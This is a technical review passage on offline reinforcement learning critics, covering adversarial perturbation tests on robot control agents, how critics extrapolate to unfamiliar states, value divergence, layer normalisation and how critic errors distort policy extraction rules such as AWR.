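Yang and colleagues examined the output of an offline critic. They trained CQL on walker2d-medium, a public dataset of about average quality from a simulated two-legged walker whose state has 17 numbers. They perturbed logged states at ε = 0.05, 0.1 and 0.14, and used the unperturbed states (ε = 0) for comparison.

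For each ε, they sampled 2,560 state-action pairs from the dataset. For each pair, they used gradient ascent to find a nearby state ŝ that changed CQL's policy as much as possible, then computed the critic's value Q(ŝ,a) for the original logged action a. For plotting, they used principal component analysis to reduce the states from 17 coordinates to four combined ones. They plotted the Q-values against one of these and smoothed the curve with a moving average.

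The Q-curves moved further from the unperturbed curve as ε grew, and Yang and colleagues conclude that CQL's Q-function is not smooth across states. They also measured the agent's reward at 100 values of ε between 0 and 0.15 and found that even small perturbations reduced it significantly. When they added RORL's smoothing term to CQL's training, the Q-curves became smoother and the agent kept more of its reward.

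This is direct evidence that the critic's estimates change, but the plot is a poor measure of how much. The horizontal axis shows the perturbed state, so points can move sideways as well as vertically. Suppose Q depends only on the plotted coordinate and rises by 100 per unit. A shift of 0.1 in that coordinate changes every estimate by 10, but the points all stay on the same line and the plot looks unchanged. The moving average can hide further changes, because an increase for one state cancels a decrease for its neighbour.

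The search also chose perturbations to maximise the change in the policy rather than in Q. The perturbation that changes the policy most may have little effect on Q, and a search on Q(ŝ,a) itself could find a larger change at the same ε. In an appendix, Yang and colleagues repeated the test with perturbations that minimise Q(s, π(ŝ)), but that search still evaluates the critic only at the true state. Both tests therefore show changes that can occur, but larger ones may be possible.

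The plot also has no threshold. A drop in Q-value from 300 to 290 is large compared with a typical advantage, but the Q-value stays positive. Determining whether the action went from better than average to worse would also require the value of the policy's average action at the same ŝ. The CQL test makes sign flips in the advantage plausible but doesn't measure how often they occur.

### Attack curves up to ε = 0.3

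In their main comparison, Yang and colleagues tested ensembles under attacks of size up to ε = 0.3. SAC-10 is an actor-critic method that trains ten critics and uses the lowest of their estimates. EDAC also uses an ensemble, but encourages the critics to have different slopes with respect to the action. Results are averaged over four training runs, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

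Yang and colleagues ran each targeted attack in two ways. The version that needs less computation tries 50 random observations within the permitted range and keeps the most harmful. The stronger version starts from 20 random observations and takes ten gradient steps from each. The table gives EDAC's average score over all attack sizes from 0 to 0.3.

| Robot | Random noise | Policy change, 50 tries | Policy change, gradient | Lowest Q, 50 tries | Lowest Q, gradient |
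|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 59.2 | 44.5 | 33.0 | 38.1 | 25.0 |
| Walker | 95.1 | 68.3 | 37.2 | 62.1 | 35.9 |
| Hopper | 72.2 | 69.7 | 45.5 | 38.3 | 23.7 |

The search method matters as much as the target. For the walker, replacing 50 random tries with a gradient search lowers the score from 62.1 to 35.9, with the same agent, target and permitted perturbations. A gap of this kind fits the earlier calculation for a robot with 17 coordinates. A report that an agent withstands perturbations of a given size means little unless it includes how thorough the search was.

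Yang and colleagues conclude that random noise is ineffective against ensembles. Their results support this for the half-cheetah and the walker but not for the hopper. They averaged the scores in two ways, with the second average giving more weight to large perturbations. If noise had no effect, the two averages would be equal, as they are for EDAC's walker at 95.1. For the hopper, the first average is 72.2 and the second is 61.7, so the agent loses reward as the noise grows. In a separate test without perturbations, EDAC with ten critics scored 103.6 on the same hopper dataset.

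SAC-10 failed to learn the hopper task, so it had almost no score to lose and averaged about 1 under every attack. Scores under attack need the unperturbed score beside them, because otherwise a failure to learn could look like perfect stability.

RORL does better than EDAC against all of the targeted attacks, but under the strongest one it still averages only 28.2 for the half-cheetah, 43.3 for the walker and 34.7 for the hopper. These scores measure the sensitivity of the whole agent, and mainly of the actor. The lowest-Q attack uses the critics to select harmful actions, but the score does not reflect how the critics themselves respond to a false observation.

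### What the attacks reveal about critic gradients

The lowest-Q attack, however, also tests the critic's slope with respect to the action, because it works well only if following that slope downwards leads to actions that are really worse. If the attack fails, the policy may be robust, or the critic may be wrong about which actions are worse.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* separates these explanations with an attack called Robust Sarsa. The attacker runs the finished policy, records its transitions and trains a new critic on them. (Sarsa is an old method that learns Q from the sequence state, action, reward, state, action.) The loss has two parts:

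- the squared difference between Q(s,a) and its usual bootstrapped target
- a penalty on the largest value of ( Q(s,â) − Q(s,a) )² among actions â close to a

The penalty discourages abrupt changes in Q when the action barely changes. The attacker then uses the new critic to search for the ŝ that minimises Q(s, π(ŝ)). A comparison attack on the same policies used critics trained without the penalty, to test whether it matters. The table shows the average rewards for agents with ordinary training. DDPG is an online actor-critic method that learns Q.

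| Agent and task | No attack | Critic without penalty | Critic with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, hopper | 3,168 | 2,757 | 779 |
| PPO, walker | 4,620 | 2,225 | 914 |
| PPO, humanoid | 5,271 | 716 | 1,036 |
| DDPG, ant | 1,487 | 700 | 336 |
| DDPG, hopper | 3,302 | 1,362 | 606 |
| DDPG, pendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 | 92 |
| DDPG, reaching arm | −4.4 | −24.1 | −21.7 |
| DDPG, walker | 1,870 | 951 | 959 |

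The pendulum is the most striking case. An attack guided by the ordinary critic had no effect, so the policy appeared completely robust. A search guided by the penalised critic found perturbations that destroyed the same policy's performance, so the ordinary critic's gradients must have led the search in the wrong direction.

A critic can have small errors in its values and still have very bad slopes. Suppose that the true value of an action a between 0 and 1 is 10 − 6a, and the critic's estimate is

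10 − 6a + 0.1 · sin(200a)

The estimate is off by at most 0.1, or about 1% of the value at a = 0. But its slope is −6 + 20 · cos(200a), which is positive over about 40% of the range. There, following the critic's gradient increases a, which always lowers the true value. Removing the ripple changes the predictions by at most 0.1, whereas removing the downward trend would cause much larger errors. The penalty can therefore suppress the ripple while the rest of the loss preserves most of the trend.

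The evidence for this explanation is good but not uniform. The penalised critic was the better guide in five of the eight cases and about equal in one. The ordinary critic was better for the humanoid and the reaching arm. The researchers also tried several penalty strengths and kept the most damaging, which gives the penalised version an advantage. That advantage alone is unlikely to explain a difference as large as 1,000 against 92, but a single comparison cannot show that ordinary critic gradients are generally useless.

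Nguyen and colleagues applied the idea to offline training. They let the attacker collect 10,000 transitions in the test environment and train a penalised critic on them. They tested TD3+BC, CQL and BCQ, which restricts the policy to actions similar to those in the log. The table gives each method's scores for the walker at ε = 0.05, combined over three datasets.

| Method | No attack | Random noise | Policy change | Agent's own critic | New penalised critic |
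|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | 73.5 | 73.0 | 70.1 | 43.7 | 48.2 |
| CQL | 55.8 | 54.9 | 42.9 | 36.7 | 13.8 |
| BCQ | 49.8 | 48.7 | 41.8 | 17.2 | 16.1 |

For CQL, an attacker who relied on the agent's own critic would seriously underestimate the danger. This may be partly because CQL's pessimism deliberately changes the values of unfamiliar actions, so its slopes need not follow the true values. For TD3+BC, however, the original critic was a slightly better guide than the new one, and for BCQ the two were almost equal. The new critic has a penalty and has also learned from the attacked policy's own behaviour, while the original critic learned only from the log. The CQL result doesn't show which of these differences made the new critic a better guide.

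The results behind these averages also differ widely between tasks. For TD3+BC on the hopper with a mixture of medium and expert data, the agent's own critic reduced the score from 111.8 to 24.9. The new critic reduced it only to 54.2, with a standard deviation of 44.5 across five training runs. Random noise lowered TD3+BC's score by about 1% on the walker but by 18% over all three robots. On the half-cheetah with mixed data, noise alone lowered the score from 91.9 to 60.1. Whether random noise is harmless therefore depends on the robot, the data and the noise distribution.

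Yang and colleagues first attacked EDAC and RORL on the walker using each agent's own critics, and RORL led by 37.3 points at the largest attack size. In a further experiment, they used the same critics against both agents, and the lead grew to 51.2 points. They suggest that EDAC's value function may still not be smooth and can mislead an attacker, which would have made EDAC look more robust than it was in the first experiment.

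Low damage from a critic-guided attack is weak evidence of robustness unless a second attack that does not depend on the same critic also does little damage. High damage is much easier to interpret. The simulator measures the reward the agent actually lost, so a large loss proves that the agent has a weakness, even if the critic that guided the attack was poor.

### Errors in the action

Like sensors, motors can introduce errors, producing more or less force than the policy requested. In *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations*, Ayabe, Otomo and colleagues (2024) simulated such faults for policies trained with BCQ, TD3+BC and IQL. They multiplied each motor command by a factor between 1 − ε and 1 + ε that stayed constant for a whole episode. ε was 0.3 for the half-cheetah and the hopper, and 0.5 for a four-legged ant.

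The study used differential evolution to look for the worst combination of factors. This search method keeps a population of candidates, combines them and retains those that cause more damage. It ran for 30 generations with up to 120 candidates and scored each one by the reward the robot actually earned. Neither the search nor the final score used a critic, so the study has no data on sign flips or critic slopes, but it does show how much harm a wrong action can do.

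The table shows the average reward before and after the worst perturbation. Each offline average combines the three offline methods, and each online average combines PPO, TD3 and SAC, two of which are online counterparts of methods above. The expert data came from an expert policy, and the medium data came from a less skilled one.

| Robot | Offline, expert data | Offline, medium data | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
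| Half-cheetah | 10,814 → 595 | 5,536 → 3,281 | 7,187 → 4,180 |
| Ant | 4,467 → −1,280 | 3,980 → 1,711 | 5,641 → 1,427 |
| Hopper | 2,533 → 376 | 1,733 → 649 | 3,039 → 426 |

Ayabe and colleagues conclude that offline methods are more vulnerable than online ones and attribute this mainly to the offline setting. Their results with expert data fit that conclusion, but their results with medium data do not. Offline agents trained on medium data kept 59% of their reward on the half-cheetah, 43% on the ant and 37% on the hopper, compared with 58%, 25% and 14% for online agents. These percentages are crude because they depend on the zero point of the reward. But they suggest that the training data, or the fast movements an expert demonstrates, which perhaps tolerate less error, matter more than the absence of online learning. Ayabe and colleagues also point to the wider range of states and actions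 in the medium data.

Steep slopes in the action, like those in the state, can be correct. If a modest change in motor force makes a robot fall, an accurate Q should drop sharply. The experiment cannot show how sharply, because it changes the force at every step, while Q(s,a) measures the effect of changing one action and then following the policy as usual. Judging a critic's slope would require changing a single action, measuring the resulting reward over many simulated episodes, and comparing the change in reward with the change the critic predicts.

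### Attacks on values inside world models

More recent tests also attack the value estimates of agents that work from camera images. A *world model* is a network that learns to predict how a situation will develop, so an agent can practise on imagined sequences. In the Dreamer family of agents, an encoder compresses each image into an internal state, and a recurrent network carries information from one step to the next. The actor and critic both use this internal state.

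Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ARB4WM*, tested four Dreamer-style agents on 20 simulated tasks, half of them robotic manipulation tasks from the MetaWorld collection. The attacker knows all the network's weights and may change every pixel by at most ε. It can choose among five objectives:

- changing the policy's action probabilities
- changing how random the policy is
- suppressing the critic's predicted value
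- moving the internal state away from its original position
- disrupting the agreement between the model's predictions and its observations

Zhang and colleagues combine these objectives with single-step and multi-step gradient attacks. They perturb every image, half of the sequence or only occasional images.

They found that attacks on the value estimate, the internal state or the learned dynamics can do as much damage as a direct attack on the policy. In the PPO experiments, by contrast, lowering V had almost no effect on the walker and the humanoid. The difference in architecture plausibly explains this. The PPO agents had separate networks for the actor and the critic, so a perturbation could affect one without affecting the other. In a Dreamer-style agent, an image can change the predicted value only by changing the internal state, which is also the actor's input. An attack on V can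 therefore reduce the agent's reward even if the actor never uses V to choose an action.

This explanation is an inference, because the two studies also differ in their tasks, inputs and attacks. A direct test would apply the same value attack to two otherwise similar agents, one with a shared internal state and one with separate networks, and record the changes in V and in the action as well as the final reward.

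Recurrent critics are harder to test because a false image changes the recurrent state, which is part of the critic's input on the next step even if the next image is correct. Zhang and colleagues report that early or frequent perturbations are especially harmful. The smallest flipping radius therefore depends on which earlier images an attacker may change as well as on the current image. A test that perturbs one image at a time could find a large margin at every step and still miss a sign flip that builds up over several steps.

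## What does a critic predict for states that the data never covered?

Small perturbations keep a critic's input close to a state in the log. When a robot enters a room that is missing from the log, the critic still outputs a value, but no training target determined it.

Ordinary offline training never uses unfamiliar states to compute its targets, as Levine and colleagues also note, although unfamiliar actions can corrupt those targets. Training still changes the values at unseen states, because the critic uses the same weights for every input, but nothing corrects errors in those values. The errors matter only when something uses the values later, such as a safety filter or further training. *Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Balanced Replay and Pessimistic Q-Ensemble* (2021) describes agents that keep learning in the environment after offline training. These agents reach unfamiliar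 states, bootstrap from inaccurate values there and can destroy a good initial policy.

Some methods deliberately query unseen states during training. Model-based methods train the agent on sequences from a world model, and these sequences can leave the region that the data cover. COMBO, as described in *Taming OOD Actions for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Yan and Zhao, 2025), extends CQL by keeping Q low for unfamiliar samples from such a model. *Dealing with the Unknown* (2021) adds a term to the critic's loss that lowers Q at states far from the dataset. Mao and colleagues train on logged states with added noise.

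Scattered data also weaken the rule that state shift is harmless in training. In a complete trajectory, each s′ is also the starting state of the next transition, so training fits Q at the states its targets use. Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, point out that this helps keep values from diverging. If a dataset keeps only a random 1% of the transitions, the next transition is missing about 99% of the time. Most targets then use a value at a state where the loss never fits Q for any action.

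### Linear growth

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so an input that moves far enough in one direction eventually stays within a single linear piece. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that predictions become almost linear soon after the input leaves the range of the training data. They trained networks on nonlinear functions and fitted straight lines to the predictions along directions from the origin. The lines always explained more than 99% of the variation. They also proved that, for an infinitely wide two-layer network, the slope along each direction approaches a constant, with an error that shrinks in inverse proportion to distance.

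The straight line can be wrong. In their tests, networks extrapolated quadratic, cosine and square-root functions badly. They extrapolated linear functions well if the training data extended in every direction from the origin, but made much larger errors when one coordinate was constant or some coordinates were always negative. Robot logs often have gaps of this kind. For example, a walking robot's log may contain almost no backward steps.

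Suppose the logged positions are evenly spaced from 0 to 10 and the critic's estimate there is 6 − 0.5x. If the line continues, the estimate crosses zero at x = 12 and reaches −4 at x = 20, whatever the true value is. The sign of the estimate far from the data therefore depends on the slope at the edge of the data. The sign of an estimated advantage, Q − V, depends on the difference between the slopes of Q and V, which training largely leaves unconstrained.

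### A return to the average

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a different pattern in image and text networks. As test inputs became less like the training data, the predictions moved towards a constant. This constant was usually close to the best prediction possible without using the input, which for squared error is the mean of the training labels. The pattern appeared across eight datasets and in both convolutional networks and transformers.

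Kang and colleagues find that a network's outputs tend toward a constant as images become less familiar. They trace this to the trained weight matrices, which respond strongly to only a few directions in the features they receive. The features of an unfamiliar image lie partly outside those directions, so their magnitude shrinks from layer to layer. Eventually the bias terms, which are the same for every input, dominate the output.

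They also found exceptions. A gradient-based attack on images of digits made the features grow and moved the predictions away from the constant. A network that estimated people's ages gave higher ages to photographs with speckled noise, possibly because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

Kang and colleagues leave Q-learning to future work, so applying their result to critics is an inference. A critic is trained on bootstrapped targets, and its estimates for unfamiliar states would move toward the average of those targets. In the example with positions from 0 to 10, that average is 3.5, so the estimate at x = 20 would be near 3.5 instead of −4. A safety critic trained mostly on safe driving would tend to give positive values in unfamiliar scenes, and a filter that relied on the sign would let the car continue.

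The default prediction can also make an agent cautious. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for naming the object in a picture. Choosing the correct class out of ten earned +1, choosing a wrong one earned −4, and declining to answer earned 0. Averaged over the training data, naming any given class earns −3.5 and declining earns 0. As the pictures became noisier, the predictions approached these averages and the agent declined more often.

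In IQL, Q would revert to the mean target and V to the τ-expectile of the logged action values, which is higher than the mean at the usual τ of 0.7. Every action would then have a negative advantage. If the log contained only the delivery robot's three actions at the junction, Q would revert to 5.67 and V to 6.69, so every action in an unfamiliar state would have an advantage of −1.02.

Linear growth and a return to the average are compatible because the inputs leave the data in different ways. Xu and colleagues moved inputs outwards, making them ever larger. Blurring or rotating a photograph keeps the pixels within their usual range but creates patterns that the weights barely respond to. A robot whose joints turn at five times any logged speed is closer to the first case, and a robot with a camera in a new building is closer to the second. But neither paper tested a critic.

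### Interpolation inside the convex hull

Li, Zhan and colleagues (2022) tested critics in *When Data Geometry Meets Deep Function*. Their agent moves along a line from −10 to 10, by up to 1 per step, and gets more reward the closer it is to 10. They trained critics on datasets of different shapes and mapped the errors in Q. The errors tended to be low inside or near the *convex hull* of the logged state-action pairs, which is the set of all weighted averages of those pairs. For dots on a sheet of paper, the convex hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them.

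They also prove a limit for very wide networks. If x₀ is the logged pair closest to x and d is the distance between them, then

|Q(x) − Q(x₀)| ≤ C · ( √(m·d) + 2d )

where m is the smaller of the two inputs' distances from the origin and C is a constant. Far from the data the limit grows in proportion to d, which is compatible with linear growth. Close to the data the square root dominates, so a distance 100 times smaller reduces the limit only about tenfold.

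This inequality compares two learned values and does not involve the true value at either point. A network's output can stay close to its prediction at x₀ while the true value changes sharply. Suppose a log contains safe states with a value of 2 on both sides of a hole in the floor, but none at the hole. The hole lies inside the convex hull of the logged states, and a critic that interpolates smoothly gives it a value of about 2. Interpolation between these states therefore gives the correct sign only if the true value does not drop below zero between them.

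The experiment had one state coordinate and one action coordinate. With more coordinates, a point can be outside the hull even if each coordinate is within its logged range. For example, if two joint angles are always equal in the log, their hull is a line, and every pair of unequal angles is outside it.

Li and colleagues argue that offline methods are often too cautious about gaps in the data. When they removed the data from two small areas on important routes through a maze, three leading methods failed, although logged paths ran close by. These failures do not show what the critics predicted in the gaps, because the methods' restrictions on the policy could have caused them even if the values were good. Li and colleagues' own method, DOGE, lets the policy choose unfamiliar actions within a learned distance of the data.

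### How extrapolation becomes divergence

With bootstrapping, poor extrapolation can make value estimates grow without limit, a process Yue and colleagues call *self-excitation*. Let x be a logged state-action pair and x* the next state with the action the policy prefers there. If Q(x) is below its target, a training step raises Q(x) and also changes Q(x*), which is part of the target. If the target rises faster than Q(x), the gap widens, the next step is larger and the cycle repeats.

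Let G(x*,x), like K in the earlier expression for error growth, measure how strongly a step at x moves the estimate at x*. With learning rate η, each step multiplies the gap by about

1 + η · ( γ · G(x*,x) − G(x,x) )

For example, let G(x,x) = 1, G(x*,x) = 1.2 and η = 0.1. At γ = 0.99, the gap grows by 1.9% per step and reaches more than six times its initial size after 100 steps. At γ = 0.8, it shrinks by 0.4% per step.

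For a whole dataset, the expression in brackets becomes a matrix, and training diverges if the matrix has an eigenvalue with a positive real part. Yue and colleagues tested this criterion with different discount factors. The estimates eventually passed a million in runs where the largest eigenvalue was positive and stayed stable in the others.

They could also predict how fast the values would grow. For a two-layer critic trained with plain gradient descent, they used the errors from steps 450 to 500 to predict a breakdown at step 605, and the network's outputs became undefined at that point. With Adam, the usual optimiser for critics, a three-layer network's values grew with the cube of training time, so doubling the training time made them about eight times as large.

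Linear extrapolation explains why G(x*,x) can exceed G(x,x). In a two-layer ReLU network with two inputs, Yue and colleagues found that a small change in the prediction at (0.1, 0.2) changed the prediction at (4, 4) about 4.5 times as much. The same change in the weights alters the output more when the inputs are larger. In diverging runs, the preferred actions moved to the edge of the permitted range, where this effect is greatest.

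The feedback therefore usually starts with unfamiliar actions at logged states. But the critic uses the same weights to compute values at unseen states, so those values can become enormous even though no training target includes them.

This analysis leaves out policy constraints and slowly updated target networks. Practical methods use both to keep training stable, but these measures are not always enough. When Yue and colleagues reduced nine robot datasets to a small random share of their transitions, every method they tested produced diverging values, including those with policy constraints or pessimism.

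### What layer normalisation can and cannot prevent

*Layer normalisation* subtracts the mean of a layer's outputs and divides the result by their standard deviation. Outputs of 1, 2 and 6 become −0.93, −0.46 and 1.39, and so do outputs of 10, 20 and 60. Making an already large input larger therefore has almost no further effect on the prediction.

Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, compared small networks on three one-dimensional functions. Outside the data, the ordinary ReLU network continued its last trend in a straight line, while networks with a single normalisation layer soon levelled off, wherever that layer was. In the example with positions from 0 to 10, levelling off would leave the estimate somewhat below its value of 1 at the edge of the data, instead of letting it fall to −4 at x = 20. If the estimate at the edge has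 the wrong sign, levelling off can preserve that error however far the state is from the data.

The paper also proves that one normalisation layer keeps the prediction of an infinitely wide network bounded for every input, when averaged over random starting weights. Without normalisation, some datasets lead to unbounded predictions. The printed limit grows with the square root of the largest label, which cannot be right, because doubling every label also doubles the average prediction. Correcting that step gives

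N · C · (largest absolute label) / λ

where N is the number of training examples, C limits how strongly the network links any two inputs, and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of those links on the training data. The limit is finite, as Ziomek and colleagues claim, but with a million transitions it would usually be far too loose to be useful.

The guarantee also depends on how training proceeds. Before any learned rescaling, 256 normalised outputs form a vector of length at most 16, so an output layer whose weight vector has length 2 can contribute at most 32. Larger weights allow larger outputs, and Ziomek and colleagues show that weights with the lowest possible training loss can produce arbitrarily large outputs. The theorem also assumes fixed labels, but a critic's labels contain its own predictions. Those predictions could therefore grow from one set of labels to the next, even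 if they have a finite limit for each set.

Yue and colleagues provide more direct evidence that normalisation stops the feedback. With normalisation, a training step had the most influence at the trained input and less at inputs farther away. In tests on a simulated walker, layer normalisation kept both the largest eigenvalue and the values low. Weight normalisation also helped, but weight decay and dropout, two common ways to reduce overfitting, did not. Batch normalisation, which uses averages over many inputs, produced strong oscillations.

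The benefit was greatest when data were scarce. The table gives total scores over the nine robot datasets when only 1% of the transitions remained.

| Method | Without layer normalisation | With layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| CQL | 50 | 300 |
| TD3+BC | 70 | 228 |

Even the improved totals average only 33 and 25 per dataset, on a scale where an expert scores 100. Preventing divergence does not supply the missing information. Layer normalisation made little difference for these methods on the full datasets, but on six maze tasks, a method with a more flexible policy averaged 80.8 with layer normalisation, compared with 29.6 for the original version.

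### Collapse and matching slopes

Two papers from 2026 examine the causes further. In *AdamO*, Qiao and colleagues extend the eigenvalue test to Adam, which averages recent gradients and rescales the step for each weight. Near the end of training, and with small enough steps, errors shrink if every eigenvalue of the rescaled matrix has a negative real part. Their equations imply that averaging alone cannot stabilize a run with a positive real eigenvalue, but rescaling can because it changes the matrix.

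Qiao, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Less Is More*, examine the squared *temporal-difference (TD) error*, the difference between a critic's estimate and its target. They imagine shifting the features of the current and next state-action pairs by random amounts of size k and k′. To first order, the variance of the error is

γ²k′² · Var(g′) + k² · Var(g) − 2γkk′ · Cov(g′, g)

where g and g′ are the critic's slopes in the directions of the two shifts. The first two terms penalise steep slopes. The covariance has a minus sign, so minimising the loss encourages slopes at successive steps to match.

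Suppose the critic has a slope of 10 at both the current and next inputs, both inputs shift by 0.1, and γ = 0.99. The estimate rises by 1 and the target by 0.99, so the error changes by 0.01. If the slope at the next input were zero, the error would change by 1. The loss can therefore barely penalise steep slopes when they match, even though such a critic may be very wrong a short distance from the data.

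The proposed remedy groups transitions with similar gradients and takes each training batch from one group. Qiao and colleagues report improvements of more than 30% on several benchmarks, especially with small datasets. In their runs, smaller covariance correlated with better scores, but this doesn't show that it caused them. The shifts are also mathematical displacements of features, so they may not correspond to any state a robot could reach.

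### New combinations of familiar objects

A state can be new even if everything in it is familiar. A driving log might contain cars and bicycles but never a particular combination of them. In *State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models*, Duan, He and colleagues (2025) trained CQL on some combinations of vehicles in a simulated roundabout and tested it on others. They compared the predicted Q-values with the reward the agent then collected, in both successful and failed episodes.

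CQL gave the new combinations values similar to those of familiar states, although the actual returns differed. Duan and colleagues describe this as a sign of memorisation and call value predictions at such states highly unreliable. The values were wrong because they hardly responded to the change, not because they varied erratically. CQL's pessimism covers only states in the dataset, so it did not prevent these errors.

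Similar averages could have two causes. If the critic had returned to a constant, its estimates would vary less across new combinations than across familiar states. If its estimates did not depend on which vehicles were present, they would vary about as much as before. The comparison gives only typical values, so it cannot separate these explanations. It also has no decision threshold, so it shows that the errors are large but not that they flip the sign of a value. For a safety filter, the most harmful error would be a positive value, similar to those for familiar states, in a dangerous new situation.

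Duan and colleagues argue that more data from the same environment would not solve the problem, because the missing combinations never occur there. This makes the test cleaner than one where the unfamiliar states are just rare.

### Are state values more reliable than action values?

Chen and colleagues propose using state values to judge unfamiliar actions. Their method, Advantage-based Diffusion Actor-Critic (ADAC), first trains a state value function, V, on logged transitions. A second network predicts the next state for any action, and ADAC uses V to compare that state with the next states that typical logged actions would produce. The action has a positive advantage if its predicted next state has a higher value than a chosen quantile of the values for typical logged actions.

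The argument for V is that training it requires no unseen actions. Chen and colleagues say that expectile regression can reliably approximate the best value supported by the data. They prove that V approaches this value as τ approaches 1, provided that an action taken in a given state always leads to the same next state. The proof assumes that the regression problem is solved exactly, so it does not cover a neural network's errors away from the data.

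When outcomes are random, the estimate can be too high even at familiar states. For example, suppose the only logged action leads to a value of 10 or 0 with equal probability. Its true value is 5, but the 0.7 expectile is 7. ADAC's main version can make this error because it applies the expectile to the whole target, including the randomness in outcomes. IQL avoids it by training Q with a separate loss. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend keeping τ below 1.

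At a familiar state, V has an advantage over Q when the action is unfamiliar, because V has no action input to extrapolate. But ADAC queries V at the predicted result of that action, which may be an unfamiliar state. V then has to extrapolate over states where Q would have extrapolated over actions, and errors in the predicted state add to the extrapolation error. The roundabout experiment tested Q, so it does not directly refute the claim about V. Still, a V trained on the same log would have no more information about the new combinations than Q had.

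ADAC averaged 80.6 on six maze tasks, against 69.6 for the closest earlier method. In a separate maze with 853 logged routes, it often found a straight path to the goal, although no logged route was straight. Such a path may well pass close to logged positions, where interpolation tends to work. The benchmark comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of using V, because ADAC used a larger critic network on most tasks. Chen and colleagues do not compare the accuracy of V and Q against true returns, so the scores are stronger evidence for the whole method than for the claim about reliability.

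On one maze dataset, the reported positive advantages that ADAC computed averaged 0.03 and the negative ones −0.04. An error of 0.05 in the difference between two state values is therefore enough to make a typical bad action look good, or a typical good one look bad.

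## How do wrong signs and slopes mislead policy extraction?

The harm caused by an error of 0.05 depends on what information the policy uses from the critic. Four extraction rules are common, and *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) gives formulas for three of them.

*Advantage-weighted regression* (AWR) trains a policy π to imitate the logged actions, with more weight on those that the critic rates highly. It maximises the average over the log of

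exp( α · (Q(s,a) − V(s)) ) · log π(a|s)

The constant α is an inverse temperature, so a larger α makes the policy more selective. A *sign filter* replaces the exponential with a yes-or-no test, so the policy imitates only actions with a positive advantage.

*DDPG+BC* combines deep deterministic policy gradient with behavioural cloning, which is plain imitation. It maximises the average of

Q(s, μ(s)) + α · log π(a|s)

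where μ(s) is the policy's mean action. Training follows the slope of Q with respect to the action, while the second term keeps the policy near the logged actions. (Here a larger α means more imitation.) TD3+BC works in the same way. *Best-of-N sampling* trains a policy by plain imitation, draws N actions from it at each step and takes the one with the highest Q.

| Rule | What it takes from the critic | Effect if a logged action's advantage falls from +0.5 to −0.5 |
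|---|---|---|
| AWR, α = 3 | Size of the advantage | Its weight falls from 4.48 to 0.22 |
| Sign filter | Sign of the advantage | It drops out of training |
| DDPG+BC | Slope of Q in the action | None, if the slope stays the same |
| Best of N | Order of the candidates' Q-values | None, unless another candidate overtakes it |

An advantage of zero has no special role in AWR. With α = 3, a fall of 1 in the advantage divides the weight by about 20, whether the advantage goes from +0.5 to −0.5 or from 2.5 to 1.5. The filter uses only the sign of the advantage, so a fall from 0.01 to −0.01 removes the example, while a fall from 2.5 to 0.1 has no effect.

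An error in V also affects the two rules differently. At the delivery robot's junction, replacing the mean with the 0.7 expectile multiplies all three AWR weights by 0.047. The robot's preferences among the actions stay the same, but the junction counts for less in training than other states. The sign filter, however, now excludes going straight from imitation.

Giving an action a low weight does not always stop the policy from imitating it. Park and colleagues point out that AWR's weights are always positive. In continuous tasks, a state usually appears in the log only once, with one action, so a flexible enough network can reproduce that action however small its weight is. In the extreme case, AWR becomes plain imitation, and it makes no difference whether the sign is correct. A filter does exclude the bad action, but the policy's choice at that state then depends on what it learned from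 neighbouring states.

In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026) present FOCAL, which sorts training examples for simulated robots and cars by the signs of two hazard estimates, one for the state and one for the logged action. A positive estimate from the hazard critic means that it predicts a violation. If both estimates are zero or negative, training raises the predicted reward. If both are positive, training lowers the predicted hazard instead. FOCAL drops examples where the signs disagree, so when only one sign is wrong, it discards an example it could have used. When both signs are wrong at a dangerous state, FOCAL trains the actor to pursue reward there.

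### Exponential weights

Keswani and colleagues also derive how errors in the advantage affect an AWR update. If the errors are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation σ, they multiply the average weight by

exp( α²σ² / 2 )

and the standard deviation of the weight, as a fraction of that average, is

√( exp(α²σ²) − 1 )

Errors that average to zero in the advantage still raise the average weight, because an overestimate adds more to the weight than an equal underestimate removes. With α = 3 and σ = 0.1, the weights average 5% too high, and their standard deviation is 31% of that average. With σ = 0.5, they average about three times the correct weight, and their standard deviation is almost three times that average.

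Practical implementations cap the weights, which limits the damage but discards information. For example, with α = 3 and a cap of 100, every advantage above 1.54 gets the same weight. The best α also varies between tasks. When Cho and colleagues adjusted α during IQL's training from a starting value of 5, it fell on three hopper datasets and rose on a maze task. The average score over 15 tasks increased from 69.3 to 73.5.

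A second theoretical result concerns the policy that training would ideally reach. At each state, this policy multiplies the behaviour policy's probabilities by exp(α · Q) and rescales them to add up to 1. Dong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching*, prove that if the critic is wrong by at most ε, the total variation distance between this policy and the correct one is at most

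½ · ( exp(2αε) − 1 )

They describe this as exponential amplification of critic errors. But total variation distance can't exceed 1, and the bound passes 1 when αε reaches about 0.55. A tighter bound on the distance is tanh(αε/2), which is never more than αε/2. It holds because the error can multiply the odds of any set of actions by at most exp(2αε).

For example, suppose the log contains two actions equally often and one is better by 0.5. With α = 3, the ideal policy takes the better action 82% of the time. If the critic underestimates that action by 0.5 and overestimates the other by 0.5, the share falls to 18%. This drop of 64 percentage points is the largest change that errors of this size can cause, whereas the exponential bound allows 954 points.

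The two results apply to different parts of AWR. In the ideal policy, rescaling within each state limits the effect of an error. The training weights are not rescaled across states, so they can grow exponentially with the error, and a single transition with a badly overestimated advantage can dominate a batch.

### Wrong slopes where the values are nearly right

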